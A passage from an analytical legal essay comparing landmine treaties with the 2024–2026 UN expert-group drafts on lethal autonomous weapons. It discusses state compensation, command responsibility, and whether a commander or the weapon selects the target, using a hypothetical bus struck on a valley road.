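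In Geneva, states have stayed close to the modest form of the view. They have reaffirmed the state's responsibility, as Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes, but their practical proposals have mostly concerned finding out what happened. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary* (2024) of its August session, the chair's draft required states to have internal mechanisms for reporting possible violations of IHL and other incidents involving autonomous weapons. Some delegations also wanted investigation mechanisms and penal sanctions, and there were several proposals for wording on state responsibility. The summary mentions no duty to compensate victims.

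### Would states pay?

Albania's example is discouraging. The Court set the compensation at £843,947 in December 1949, but Albania refused to pay, and the two governments did not settle the matter until the 1990s. Most disputes never reach a judgment, because the Court needs the consent of both states. Crootof found that 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them.

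Crootof replies that states object more to admitting guilt than to paying. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised it to fire despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. The United States soon offered the families compensation, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to settle Iran's case, but it never admitted fault. Between 2001 and early 2007 it also paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq.

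Crootof is probably right about guilt, but these examples are little help in judging whether states would accept a duty to pay. A government that pays voluntarily can choose whom to pay and how much, and it may be more generous to people whose support it needs than to an enemy's civilians. Crootof thinks states will come to accept a duty because public outcry after a disaster would otherwise lead to wider criminal liability. Flight 655 counts against this prediction, since by Crootof's own account the United States never publicly punished anyone for shooting it down.

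### Would payment become a price for killing?

Strict liability is supposed to work by putting a price on harm, but a rich army might decide that it can afford to pay for hitting a bus occasionally. If the attack was unlawful, the payment looks like buying permission to break the law.

Supporters can answer that states now pay nothing for a lawful mistake, so even a modest payment would discourage mistakes more than the present rules do. Paying also would not make an unlawful attack lawful. The state would still have to stop the violation, and anyone who had acted wilfully could still go to prison. Michael Reisman, a legal scholar whom Crootof quotes, goes further and argues that an attacker should pay compensation promptly even for deaths that were lawful collateral damage.

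A more practical problem is that the person who makes the decision does not pay, and I find no good answer to it in the proposal.

The commander decides how long the weapon stays active, but the finance ministry pays for the bus, perhaps years later. Unless the army passes some of the consequences down to the unit, the payment will have little effect on the commander's decision.

### Would it protect commanders?

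The judges at Nuremberg said that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities". A critic might fear that once the state has paid, nobody will bother to look for the reckless officer. The case of Flight 655 fits this pattern, since it ended in a settlement and nobody was publicly punished.

Crootof replies that the same act can be both a war crime and a war tort, just as an assault can lead to both a prosecution and a claim for damages. Commanders may also face little criminal liability for the state to shield them from. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that command responsibility would rarely apply to them, because a robot cannot have the mental state that a crime requires.

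The reply works in principle, but strict liability makes it less likely that the facts will come out. Families have less legal need to find out how the weapon came to hit the bus if they don't have to prove it, and the state has good reason to pay quickly and close the case. Requiring proof of fault would not solve this, since Ethiopia's mine claims failed because the proof was missing. It would be better to combine automatic payment with a compulsory investigation and make the state publish the findings. The reporting mechanisms in the 2024 draft were internal, so an army could have complied without telling the families anything.

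### What the passengers' families would get

On the ambitious form of this view, the state that put the weapon on the valley road owes the families compensation in all three versions. The families would have to show that the state's weapon destroyed the bus, but not what the commander knew. Even that could be difficult to prove with a buried mine if both armies had fought over the valley. It might be easier with an AI munition if the system kept a log and the army released it.

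Existing law offers them less. Their government could claim reparation if the attack was unlawful, but the claim might fail for lack of evidence, as Ethiopia's did. Once active hostilities end, whoever controls the valley must deal with the leftover mines in version (a), any mines whose timers failed in version (b), and any unexploded munitions in version (c). If a leftover mine kills a farmer in year five, none of the three treaties entitles the farmer's family to compensation from the army that laid it.

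Strict liability, the most convincing part of the view, would fill that gap. But it would not settle whether the commander should have closed the road. Even if the state paid every family in full, they might never learn whether the commander knew about the bus.

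## What the autonomous-weapons talks took from mine law

Any new duty to keep buses off the valley road, or to tell the families what happened, would have to come from rules that states are still drafting. The drafting began in 2024, when Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, proposed a "rolling text" and then revised it between sessions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is the most useful version to compare with mine law because it contains several clauses that states later deleted.

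The group's agenda, reproduced in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), required it to take into account "the example of existing Protocols within the Convention", two of which are about mines. This does not prove that any particular clause came from those two protocols. People who draft weapons treaties often copy from one another, so a familiar phrase could have come from several sources.

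### Shared wording

Four clauses of the December draft resemble passages in the mine treaties:

| December clause | Likely model | Words in common | Missing from the December clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| V.4, enforcement | Amended Protocol II, Article 14 | "all appropriate steps", "prevent and suppress violations" | Penal sanctions |
| III.7.D, switching off | Amended Protocol II, Article 6 | Self-destruction, self-deactivation, self-neutralization | Any requirement for a back-up |
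| III.7.E, area of use | Amended Protocol II, Article 5 | "perimeter" | Marking, guards and fences |
| III.4, weapons kept for training | Mine Ban Convention, Article 3 | Retention and transfer for training, in the minimum number | Detection and clearance as purposes |

The enforcement clause is the closest match. Both Article 14 and clause V.4 require states to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory" under their jurisdiction. Article 9 of the Mine Ban Convention also uses the phrase "prevent and suppress", but it refers to "legal, administrative and other measures" and to prohibited activity, so Amended Protocol II is the more likely source.

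Clause V.4 copies from Article 14 but leaves out the part that matters most to an authoriser, the requirement for penal sanctions against people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol. Article 9 of the Mine Ban Convention also calls for penal sanctions. The clause also omits the words "or control", which in both mine treaties extend the duty to territory that a state holds without legal authority over it. This omission matters more for armed groups in occupied territory than for the commander in the valley, because a state's own soldiers remain under its jurisdiction wherever they are.

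Clause III.7.D uses three technical terms from mine law. One of them, self-neutralization, means that a built-in mechanism makes the munition inoperable without blowing it up. Article 6 of Amended Protocol II uses all three terms together in its rule on scatterable anti-vehicle mines. The wording may have reached the draft indirectly, since the United States had already listed self-destruct mechanisms as a possible precaution in its 2019 paper on autonomous weapons.

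The duty is weaker than the one in the mine protocol. States "should" ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it has one of the three mechanisms. An army could therefore rely on an off switch alone, which would not work once the operator lost contact with the weapon. The 1996 rules called for a mechanism that works by itself because nobody was expected to be in contact with a scattered mine.

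The link between the two perimeters is much more doubtful. Under Amended Protocol II, soldiers mark the perimeter on the ground and keep civilians out of it. The perimeter in clause III.7.E keeps the weapon in and could exist only in its software, so the bus driver would not know where it was. A closer source for such limits is the expert group's 2023 report, in which the group asked states to limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. In den Bosch told delegates that one of the paragraphs on control was essentially in line with that report.

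The clause on training probably descends from the mine ban through the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The mine ban lets members keep "the minimum number absolutely necessary" of mines to develop and practise ways of finding, clearing and destroying them. The 2008 convention, which bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, adapted this rule and added acquisition and the development of countermeasures. Both additions appear in clause III.4. But the clause fits autonomous weapons badly. A clearance team needs real mines to test its detectors, and mines can be counted. If a munition is unlawful only because its classifier is bad, a software update might make the whole stockpile lawful at once, and it is hard to say what the minimum quantity of a program would be.

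All four links are inferred from wording. The clearest documented borrowing is from the CCW itself. On 3 September 2026 the chair explained that he had aligned one paragraph with the Convention's preamble, which every party had already accepted. He named no mine treaty in his account of the changes. The ICRC's paragraph 35 bis obviously reuses the trigger words of the mine ban, but it was an outside proposal to add to the draft.

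The December draft omits some of the most concrete duties in mine law. It would not require an army to record where it had released its weapons, warn civilians about them, or collect the ones that failed to explode.

### The accountability section

Section V of the December draft covers responsibility for autonomous weapons. Under it, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions", because responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The statement about machines goes back to the 2019 guiding principles. The phrase "for their decisions" is close to the wording of the 2017 American paper.

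Amended Protocol II, by contrast, makes each party to a conflict responsible for all its mines, however carefully its soldiers laid them. Section V could have made a state responsible for every autonomous weapon it activates. Instead, it ties responsibility to decisions, which leaves open whether anyone is responsible when every decision was reasonable and the weapon still hit the bus.

States must also ensure individual accountability, partly by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". The weapon must therefore belong to a unit whose officers give its operators orders and answer for them to their own superiors. The Hague Regulations of 1907 already contained this idea, recognising militias as lawful fighters only if they had a commander responsible for his subordinates, among other conditions. The chain-of-command clause rules out a weapon that nobody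 in particular has released, but it does not identify who in the chain is to blame. In version (c) of the valley road case, the chain might include the commander, the officer who reported that the road was clear and the technician who loaded the target profile, and each could blame the other two without contradicting the clause.

Most of the rest of section V is about helping these people understand the weapon. States should provide usable interfaces, written instructions and training. Article 14 of Amended Protocol II similarly requires armed forces to issue instructions and train their personnel. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed these measures as part of meaningful human control. The measures also make it easier to hold an authoriser to account, because a commander who has been taught the classifier's weaknesses can hardly claim not to know about them.

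### From December to September

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the expert group adopted its report by consensus. Paragraph 25 characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

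The phrase "operating together" came late. A November 2024 draft had "integrated combination", and the December 2025 draft changed "integrated" to "functionally integrated". A later version, which Sari (2026) quotes, applied "functionally integrated" to the technological components. The chair thought the final wording meant the same and avoided terms that delegations might interpret differently. EJIL: Talk! questions this. A launcher is functionally integrated with its missile, but a weather station that sends data to the battery is not, because the missile can be fired without it. "Operating together" could cover the weather station, and in a network of sensors and weapons the combination may change from one strike to the next, which makes it harder to say exactly what a commander has authorised.

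The adopted wording also makes loss of life part of the characterization. The December draft stated that a system still counted if someone used it only to damage objects or cause injury.

Elsewhere the changes were mostly cuts. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly known in English as Hankyoreh 21, compares the final report with a draft from June. Human Rights Watch lists further losses. Put beside the December draft, the result looks like this:

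| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Removed |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons | States to refrain, with an exception for training | Removed |
| Role of people | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Removed |
| Number of engagements | Limited or restricted | Removed |
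| Changes to the mission by the weapon itself | None that are significant without human intervention | Removed |
| Targets | "Military objects" | Restriction gone by July |
| Predictability and traceability | Not mentioned | Added by June, then removed |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Recommended | Removed |
| Design and development | Had to take the rules into account | References removed |
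| Responsibility and accountability | Section V | Kept, with changes to wording |

The December draft restricted targets to "military objects", a looser phrase than "military objectives by nature", but this restriction was removed before the final session. The ICRC nevertheless reads the December clause as a restriction to military objectives by nature, and in August it asked states to restore such a restriction. The chair's account of the September revisions does not mention that one was added.

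The predictability language, whose removal drew complaints, was not in the December draft. By June the chair had added a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon works. Russia, India and Israel objected on 2 September that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, describing traceability, for example, as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone could reconstruct them. Turkey said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. All four terms were gone from the final report. According to the chair's later summary, the remaining requirement is that people be able to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects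 in different circumstances. This is close to the December draft.

The objection that the terms were unclear was weak once someone had supplied definitions. Losing traceability harms accountability more than losing the other three terms, because an investigator needs a record of what the classifier detected before the weapon struck the bus. The head of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who followed the sessions in Geneva, told 한겨레21 that the cut weakened the basis for finding out, after an accident, what had gone wrong.

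States also disagreed over the clause banning the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limit". It argued that the law requires an attacker to make a reasonable assessment of the expected harm from the information available, and does not make foreseeing the weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States considered the clause redundant because another one already required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause fully reflected existing law and had long been in the draft without any delegation questioning it.

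Israel's point had some basis in the text of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects "cannot be limited" as it requires but does not mention anticipating those effects. Still, it is hard to see how a commander could limit effects that he or she had no means of anticipating. And if the clause merely repeated existing law, as the American objection implied, keeping it would have created no new obligations.

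The clause on manufacturing and stockpiling was dropped for a more technical reason. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations, which Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted. The draft also lost its exception for training, which had been its one visible link to the Mine Ban Convention.

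The core of the paragraph on the human role, number 36 in the July draft, survived. It still requires control and human judgment to ensure that use of the weapon complies with the law, and the report specifies how people exercise them. According to Human Rights Watch, that law is now only IHL, whereas the December draft referred to international law in general. The chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which might be slightly broader.

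States even disagreed about the order of the words "judgement" and "control". Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to act on those decisions, for example by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. Portugal, Pakistan and others wanted to keep "human judgement and control", because in "control and human judgment" the word "human" no longer clearly applies to control, and a state might argue that the machine can exercise it. States adopted the second wording, which makes it easier to say that a person judged the attack when authorising it and that software controlled it from then on.

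It is unclear whether the self-destruct clause survived. The December draft listed five measures for keeping people in control, and the ICRC counted four in the July draft. The missing measure is probably the clause on perimeters and military objects, which suggests that the self-destruct clause was still there in July. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the provisions lost in September, but that is weak evidence that it survived, because the list also omits the limit on engagements, which was removed. The chair's summary refers only to "relevant measures".

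The accountability section was weakened less. In the last days of the session, one delegation still praised the recognition that accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and the chair later listed responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements. But he had rewritten two paragraphs near the end to reflect states' differing obligations, and cut one to its essentials to avoid "interfering in internal matters". These were apparently the ones on suppressing violations and investigating incidents. If so, the clause closest to Amended Protocol II lost some of its force as well.

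### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations. It asked the parties to the CCW, who were due to hold their Seventh Review Conference in November, to endorse the set of elements and decide how the work should continue.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting in September at which Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more deliberation would not settle the outstanding issues. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should decide how to exercise human control. China hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept.

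The United States had been less categorical in the expert group. On 3 September its delegate said that the chair's text was broadly sound as a framework and basis for further work, and that the remaining problem was to state the law accurately for countries that belong to different treaties. Turkey joined the consensus on the report but insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

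By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the conference launch such negotiations, but the proposal failed. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the parties agreed on 21 November to spend two more years on the subject and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

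Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start in 2026. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The mine talks of 1995 and 1996 ran under the same consensus rule as the autonomous-weapons talks, and their outcome disappointed campaigners just as much. But they produced a binding treaty, Amended Protocol II, with deadlines, penal sanctions and limits on failure rates. Thirty years later, the same forum could not agree that its text on autonomous weapons should be binding.

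### Why the mine campaign may be a poor guide

In 1996 the disappointed governments pursued a ban outside the existing talks. That October Canada invited them to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and they did. The 70 parties that favour negotiations could try the same with autonomous weapons.

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier ones against blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and concluded that activists were following a model that did not suit their subject. A mine is a distinct object, and a photograph of an amputee can show the harm it does, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and in 2020 campaigners had few victims to point to. The claim that the weapons cannot tell soldiers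 from civilians was also risky, because better technology might make it false. Rosert and Sauer recommended putting more weight on human dignity, reconsidering the choice of forum, and asking for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

Several of these points have held up well. The trouble over "operating together" is to be expected when lawyers try to define a function. States also moved towards the kind of rule that Rosert and Sauer preferred. The requirement of control and human judgment became central to the text, and no draft included a ban modelled on the mine treaty. The dignity argument has had less influence, and the adopted report drops even the short reference to ethical considerations.

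The choice of forum is the hardest part of their advice to assess. The November conference confirmed that one or two military powers can hold up the CCW indefinitely, which is an argument for leaving. The mine ban, negotiated as a separate treaty, bound most of the world's governments within a few years, but China, Russia and the United States stayed out. Many armies could give up anti-personnel mines because their own officers doubted that the mines were worth much. Few people doubt the value of autonomous weapons, and Russia told the preparatory meeting that it already saw "big advantages" in them. A treaty without the main developers would still settle what a Belgian or Brazilian commander may authorise, but it would do little to protect civilians from weapons released by a Russian or American commander.

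### Which position the agreed text supports

The September report mostly supports the view that whoever authorises deployment is responsible under existing law. Responsibility stays with people and states, and their duties come from IHL. States deleted the clauses that might have gone further. Turkey could join the consensus while maintaining that the report created no new legal standard, and little in the text refutes that position.

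Supporters of limits got a report that treats control as a requirement and lists measures for exercising it, which is more than the general rules of IHL contain. But they lost the limit on engagements and the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. The ban had stated their position most directly.

Some people think that whoever authorises a weapon cannot be held responsible for it when it is set off by a person. They did not get a ban on targeting people. States remain responsible for their wrongful acts, but the chair's summary of the elements mentions no duty to compensate anyone for a lawful mistake.

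The agreed text therefore changes little for the commander in the valley. An investigator would still ask whether the decision to deploy was reasonable on the information available. A rule on traceability would have changed the evidence by requiring the army to be able to show why the classifier mistook a bus for a troop carrier.

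## Whether the authoriser or the weapon chooses the target

An investigator who asks whether the commander's decision was reasonable assumes that the commander made the decision that mattered. On the valley road, the commander chose the place, the hours and the kind of target, but did not choose the bus. If a mine and an AI munition come to strike a particular victim in the same way, the rules on mines are a precedent, and a government that accepts them needs a good reason to reject similar rules for AI weapons. If the two work differently, mine law is only an analogy, which may supply ideas but cannot establish who is responsible for the AI weapon.

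### What the two have in common

A soldier who buries an anti-vehicle mine decides where to put it and, by choosing the model, roughly how heavy a vehicle must be to set it off. An operator who launches an AI munition decides where it may search and what kind of target it may attack. After that, neither controls which vehicle the weapon destroys. The weapon fires if a sensor reading fits its target profile. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, calls such profiles "a technical necessity" for every system that finds and strikes targets by itself.

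In 2019 the United States left open whether activating a weapon counts as an attack. The ICRC, which classes mines as simple autonomous weapons, answers this question by analogy with mines. In its view, each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It cites Amended Protocol II, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine. The commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, just as anyone laying a minefield must.

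People also do more of the choosing than the word "autonomous" suggests. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO selects a target when it has time to plan. The alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets. Intelligence staff build a file on each candidate and check its sources, and legal advisers consider whether an attack would be lawful. The commander approves a list, and just before firing, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the listed target.

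Autonomous weapons so far take over only the last part of this process. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that even in that part, people choose the criteria, build the profile and set the confidence required for a match before launch. Sari concludes that no autonomous weapon selects targets entirely by itself. The same could be said of a mine, since engineers set its fuze and an officer chooses which road to mine.

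American military definitions support the comparison too, because they depend on how people use a weapon. A missile that can recognise tanks is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds. A mine that soldiers bury to stop whatever tanks come along is closer to the circling missile.

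### Waiting, searching and learning

Sari nevertheless puts mines in a different class, because mines and booby-traps typically "apply no discriminating criteria and make no comparative choice" and merely react to what happens around them. Selecting a target means preferring one candidate to another, whereas a pressure plate fires under the first vehicle that is heavy enough.

Sari contrasts the mine with the Harpy, an Israeli munition for destroying air-defence radars. The Harpy flies to an area that its operator has chosen and circles there, comparing each radar signal it detects with a stored library of hostile ones. If it finds a match, it dives on the radar, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. Nobody has to know where the radar is before launch. Civilians can keep out of a marked minefield but have no such way of avoiding a weapon that flies around looking for targets.

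The Harpy's user can still state the test it applies, which is whether a signal is in its library, and transmitting that signal is what makes the object a hostile radar. As a harder case, Sari imagines a weapon similar to the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose manufacturer says it learns the features of a type of target before the strike. The imagined weapon would search an area for both air-defence systems and artillery, rank the objects it found and divide its attack among them. It would recognise them by learned proxies, such as features that went together with artillery in its training data, rather than by the facts that make a gun a lawful target. The user could name the category but not the rule by which the program put an object into it, whereas anyone can read the rule for a pressure plate in its manual.

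Taddeo and Blanchard draw the line differently, classing a landmine as automatic because a footstep causes it to explode and it pursues no goal. They define an autonomous weapon as one that can at least change its own internal states to achieve a goal without another agent's direct intervention. A system with fixed, hand-written rules can meet this definition. Some systems are also adaptable, meaning they can change the rules by which they move from one state to the next. Taddeo and Blanchard link responsibility gaps to adaptability, and they complain that of the twelve definitions they compared, only the French and Chinese ones emphasised it.

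The line between automatic and autonomous is less sharp than they suggest. A scatterable mine that arms itself after landing and destroys itself 30 days later changes its own state twice without human intervention. Its designers gave it a purpose, just as the Harpy's designers did. Objecting that the mine has no goal would therefore make the distinction depend on what it means for a machine to have a goal, which is a question poorly suited to a court.

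Adaptability is a better criterion. It separates a weapon that behaves as it did in testing from one whose rules may change after the commander has authorised it. A pressure plate's rules do not change, and those of many AI weapons need not either, because the manufacturer can freeze a classifier before delivery. The classifier then applies the same test throughout the war, even though nobody can write the test down.

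### Verifying a vehicle that has not arrived

Sari argues that the duty to check whether a target is military, which is part of the rule of precautions, applies to the particular object under attack rather than to its class. A commander may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object on the road ahead is a rocket launcher or a lorry. A commander who activates a weapon that will find its own targets has no particular object to check yet, and so cannot complete the duty at that point.

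The ICRC holds that people must make all the legal judgments and must make them before activation. Sari thinks this position, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe. Sari would instead let the machine do part of the verifying, if it can meet the standard the law sets for people. Where a human check is feasible and would be more reliable, the commander would normally still have to provide one.

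Lawyers have not settled how specific a target must be. The law forbids attacks not directed at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023) reports that some people think a class of targets can count as one. If they are right, a commander who orders an attack on armoured vehicles has already chosen a specific objective. Otherwise, the choice is not complete until the weapon finds a particular vehicle.

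Sari's argument does not extend to mines, which are an awkward case for it. Neither a soldier nor a machine verifies the vehicle that drives over a buried mine, yet the 1980 Protocol left such mines lawful by attaching the duties to their placement. This may mean that the law lets a commander do all the checking beforehand, as the ICRC holds, or that states made a special arrangement for mines and would have to agree on another for AI weapons. The treaty text is compatible with both readings. But Sari's practical point also holds for mines, because a check made beforehand cannot show whether the vehicle that later drives over the mine is a bus.

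### A mine under the 2026 characterization

The expert group's report does not settle whether a mine is an autonomous weapon, although its wording comes close to covering one. In the adopted wording, which EJIL: Talk! quotes, a system must be "capable of" each function. Taken term by term, the comparison looks like this:

| Term | Buried mine, version (a) | AI munition, version (c) |
|---|---|---|
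| Weapon and components operating together | Charge and fuze | Warhead, sensors and classifier |
| Identifying | Only if reacting to weight is enough | Yes, by matching a profile |
| Selecting | Doubtful, since it compares nothing | Yes, by rejecting vehicles that do not match |
| Engaging, with loss of life | Yes | Yes |
| No intervention by an operator | Yes | Yes |

The doubtful entries depend on two verbs whose meaning delegates have argued about for years. Sari counts at least five senses of "identify" in the talks. In the weakest sense, a system identifies something when a sensor detects it, so a pressure plate qualifies. In September 2025, delegates discussed a stricter definition that required the system to scan its surroundings and match what it finds against a profile. A pressure plate would not meet that definition because it doesn't scan, but the drafters dropped the definition.

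Before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded how it understood some of the other words. According to a United Nations transcript, the phrase "is capable of" applies to everything after it. Neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters, and the group had rejected proposals to make them matter. A government therefore cannot exclude a mine just by arguing that its main purpose is to block a road. Nor can it exclude a more sophisticated weapon just because the manufacturer sells it as a mine.

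The characterization excludes a system if the attackers themselves have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers had identified. A category within which the system picks its own targets, such as "any heavy vehicle on this road", does not count as a specific group, so this exclusion does not apply to an ordinary anti-vehicle minefield.

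But suppose scouts report a tank company an hour away, and the commander scatters mines in its path. The commander has identified a particular formation, so the exclusion might apply. Yet the mines are the same and would destroy a bus that got there before the tanks. The exclusion would then depend on what the weapon's users had in mind, which is strange in a text based on what a weapon can do. The exclusion makes better sense for a homing missile, which someone fires at a target that is already there.

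Governments have avoided the question by leaving mines to another treaty. Sari quotes a 2025 American paper which finds that Amended Protocol II "already provides a sound legal framework" for them. This division is tidy, but it does not show that mines and autonomous weapons differ in who chooses the target.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons makes a similar division. It excludes mines, along with unguided munitions and those that an operator steers by hand. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, describes the January 2023 text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update since 2012. The update kept the exclusion of mines.

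The exclusion is only weak evidence that American officials see mines and autonomous weapons as different in kind, since the United States compared a minefield with an autonomous system in 2019 and has a separate policy on mines. But whether a weapon is labelled a mine has practical consequences, because the directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Software that recognises tanks might need that review if it is installed in a drone but not if it is installed in a mine.

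### The switch on the Spider

The American Spider system shows that it may be hard to tell from a weapon's hardware whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. Soldiers set out units that carry small grenade launchers and throw tripwires across the ground. When someone trips a wire, an operator at a control station receives a signal and decides whether to fire. The original design also had a "battlefield override" that, when switched on, made the tripwire fire the grenade directly.

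Someone who caught the Spider's wire could face the same grenade whether the override was on or off. An operator had to decide on the attack when the override was off. Turning it on made the Spider a victim-activated weapon, so a member of the Mine Ban Convention could not lawfully have used it in that setting. The Army later dropped the feature.

An investigator looking into a death would want to know who turned the override on, because that person, not the grenade launcher, removed the last human decision for everyone who came along afterwards. AI weapons can have similar settings. Sari notes that the SPICE-250's manufacturer leaves it to the user's policy and rules of engagement whether the bomb may strike another object if it cannot find its assigned target. Whoever authorises such a weapon decides how much of the choice of target to give up, and that decision is easy to trace if the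 army records it.

### Mines that detect their targets at a distance

Newer Russian mines fall between the pressure plate and the Harpy. The PTKM-1R stands on the ground and uses acoustic and seismic sensors to detect approaching vehicles. When a suitable vehicle comes within a few dozen metres, the mine tilts its launcher and throws a submunition into the air above the vehicle. The submunition's own sensor finds the vehicle from above and triggers a charge that drives a metal slug through the thin roof armour. The POM-3, an anti-personnel mine, uses a seismic sensor to detect footsteps and then launches a fragmentation charge, so nobody has to step on it.

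Neither mine fits the description of a weapon that passively reacts to touch. The PTKM-1R stays where soldiers put it, but its submunition briefly searches the ground below and may hit a vehicle that never crossed the spot where the mine stood. The mine also applies some criteria, since its sensors have to distinguish a vehicle worth attacking from other noise. Sari's word "typically" allows for mines like this, as does Sauer's distinction between tripwire mines and mines whose sensors tell vehicles apart.

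The PTKM-1R therefore more plausibly meets the 2026 characterization than a pressure mine does. Yet the commander who places it is in much the same position as one who buries pressure mines, because both know where the weapon is and roughly what sets it off, but not which vehicle will come. The main practical difference is that a warning sign or roadblock has to be further from the PTKM-1R.

### Would a cleverer mine restore the decision?

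Sauer thinks the debate about anti-vehicle mines has already settled that the mine selects the target. States have accepted this, so the remaining task is to make the mine select targets better. He imagines an AI-enabled PARM with extra sensors, connected to an encrypted network through which soldiers could switch it on or off. He measures human control by whether people can foresee what a weapon will do, step in while it is working, and trace the outcome afterwards. The new mine would do better on all three. Sauer calls anti-tank mines a niche in which more autonomy is "straightforwardly better" than less.

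According to the ICRC, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is designed to detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. But in 1997 states refused to exempt anti-personnel mines that could supposedly spare civilians, so they have been more willing to rely on a sensor to find a vehicle than to tell whether a person is a civilian.

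The ICRC replies that a sensor-based fuze does not by itself fulfil the duty to take feasible precautions. If soldiers could have closed the road, or used a weapon that let someone intervene before the strike, the fuze does not excuse the commander's failure to do so. The ICRC does accept that technical features matter in choosing between autonomous weapons. A commander who has both mines might therefore be obliged to use Sauer's instead of the old one, but would still have to take feasible precautions to protect traffic.

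Better classification also has limits. Both Russia and Ukraine use the T-72, the tank in Sauer's example, so even a mine that recognised it perfectly could not identify which side it belonged to. Nor could it detect whether the crew were trying to surrender. Sauer's remote control would let a person make these distinctions. Soldiers could switch the mines off to let their own tanks cross, and could do the same for a surrendering crew if someone were watching. Sauer asks whether a mine that loses its communications link should make itself inoperable. Under his own standard of control, it probably should.

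If the AI mine would kill fewer civilians, that is a strong reason to prefer it to the old PARM. But even if it matches targets more accurately, nobody has considered the particular vehicle it attacks. People who already accept anti-vehicle mines have little reason to object to a more selective one, but they cannot say that it restores a human decision.

### Which differences matter for responsibility

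The dispute over whether a weapon reacts or selects is about definitions and has little bearing on responsibility. In all three versions of the valley road weapon, a person set the conditions and nobody considered the bus, so the mine rules that put duties on whoever places the weapon are a precedent for autonomous weapons.

A weapon's ability to move matters when it changes whom the weapon might reach. The munitions in version (c) wait near the road, so a roadblock would protect the bus from them about as well as from a mine. If they could search the whole valley, the commander would have to know about every farm track in it. The rules on fencing and marking mines would then be less useful, although a hard limit on the search area could make them somewhat more useful again.

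Ranking targets is a more serious departure from how mines work. When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A buried mine does not select among targets. A munition that finds three tanks, one of them beside a school, may have to select one, and the commander who launched it did not know there would be three. Mine law does not address this choice, so the authoriser must either set the order of preference beforehand or keep somebody available to choose.

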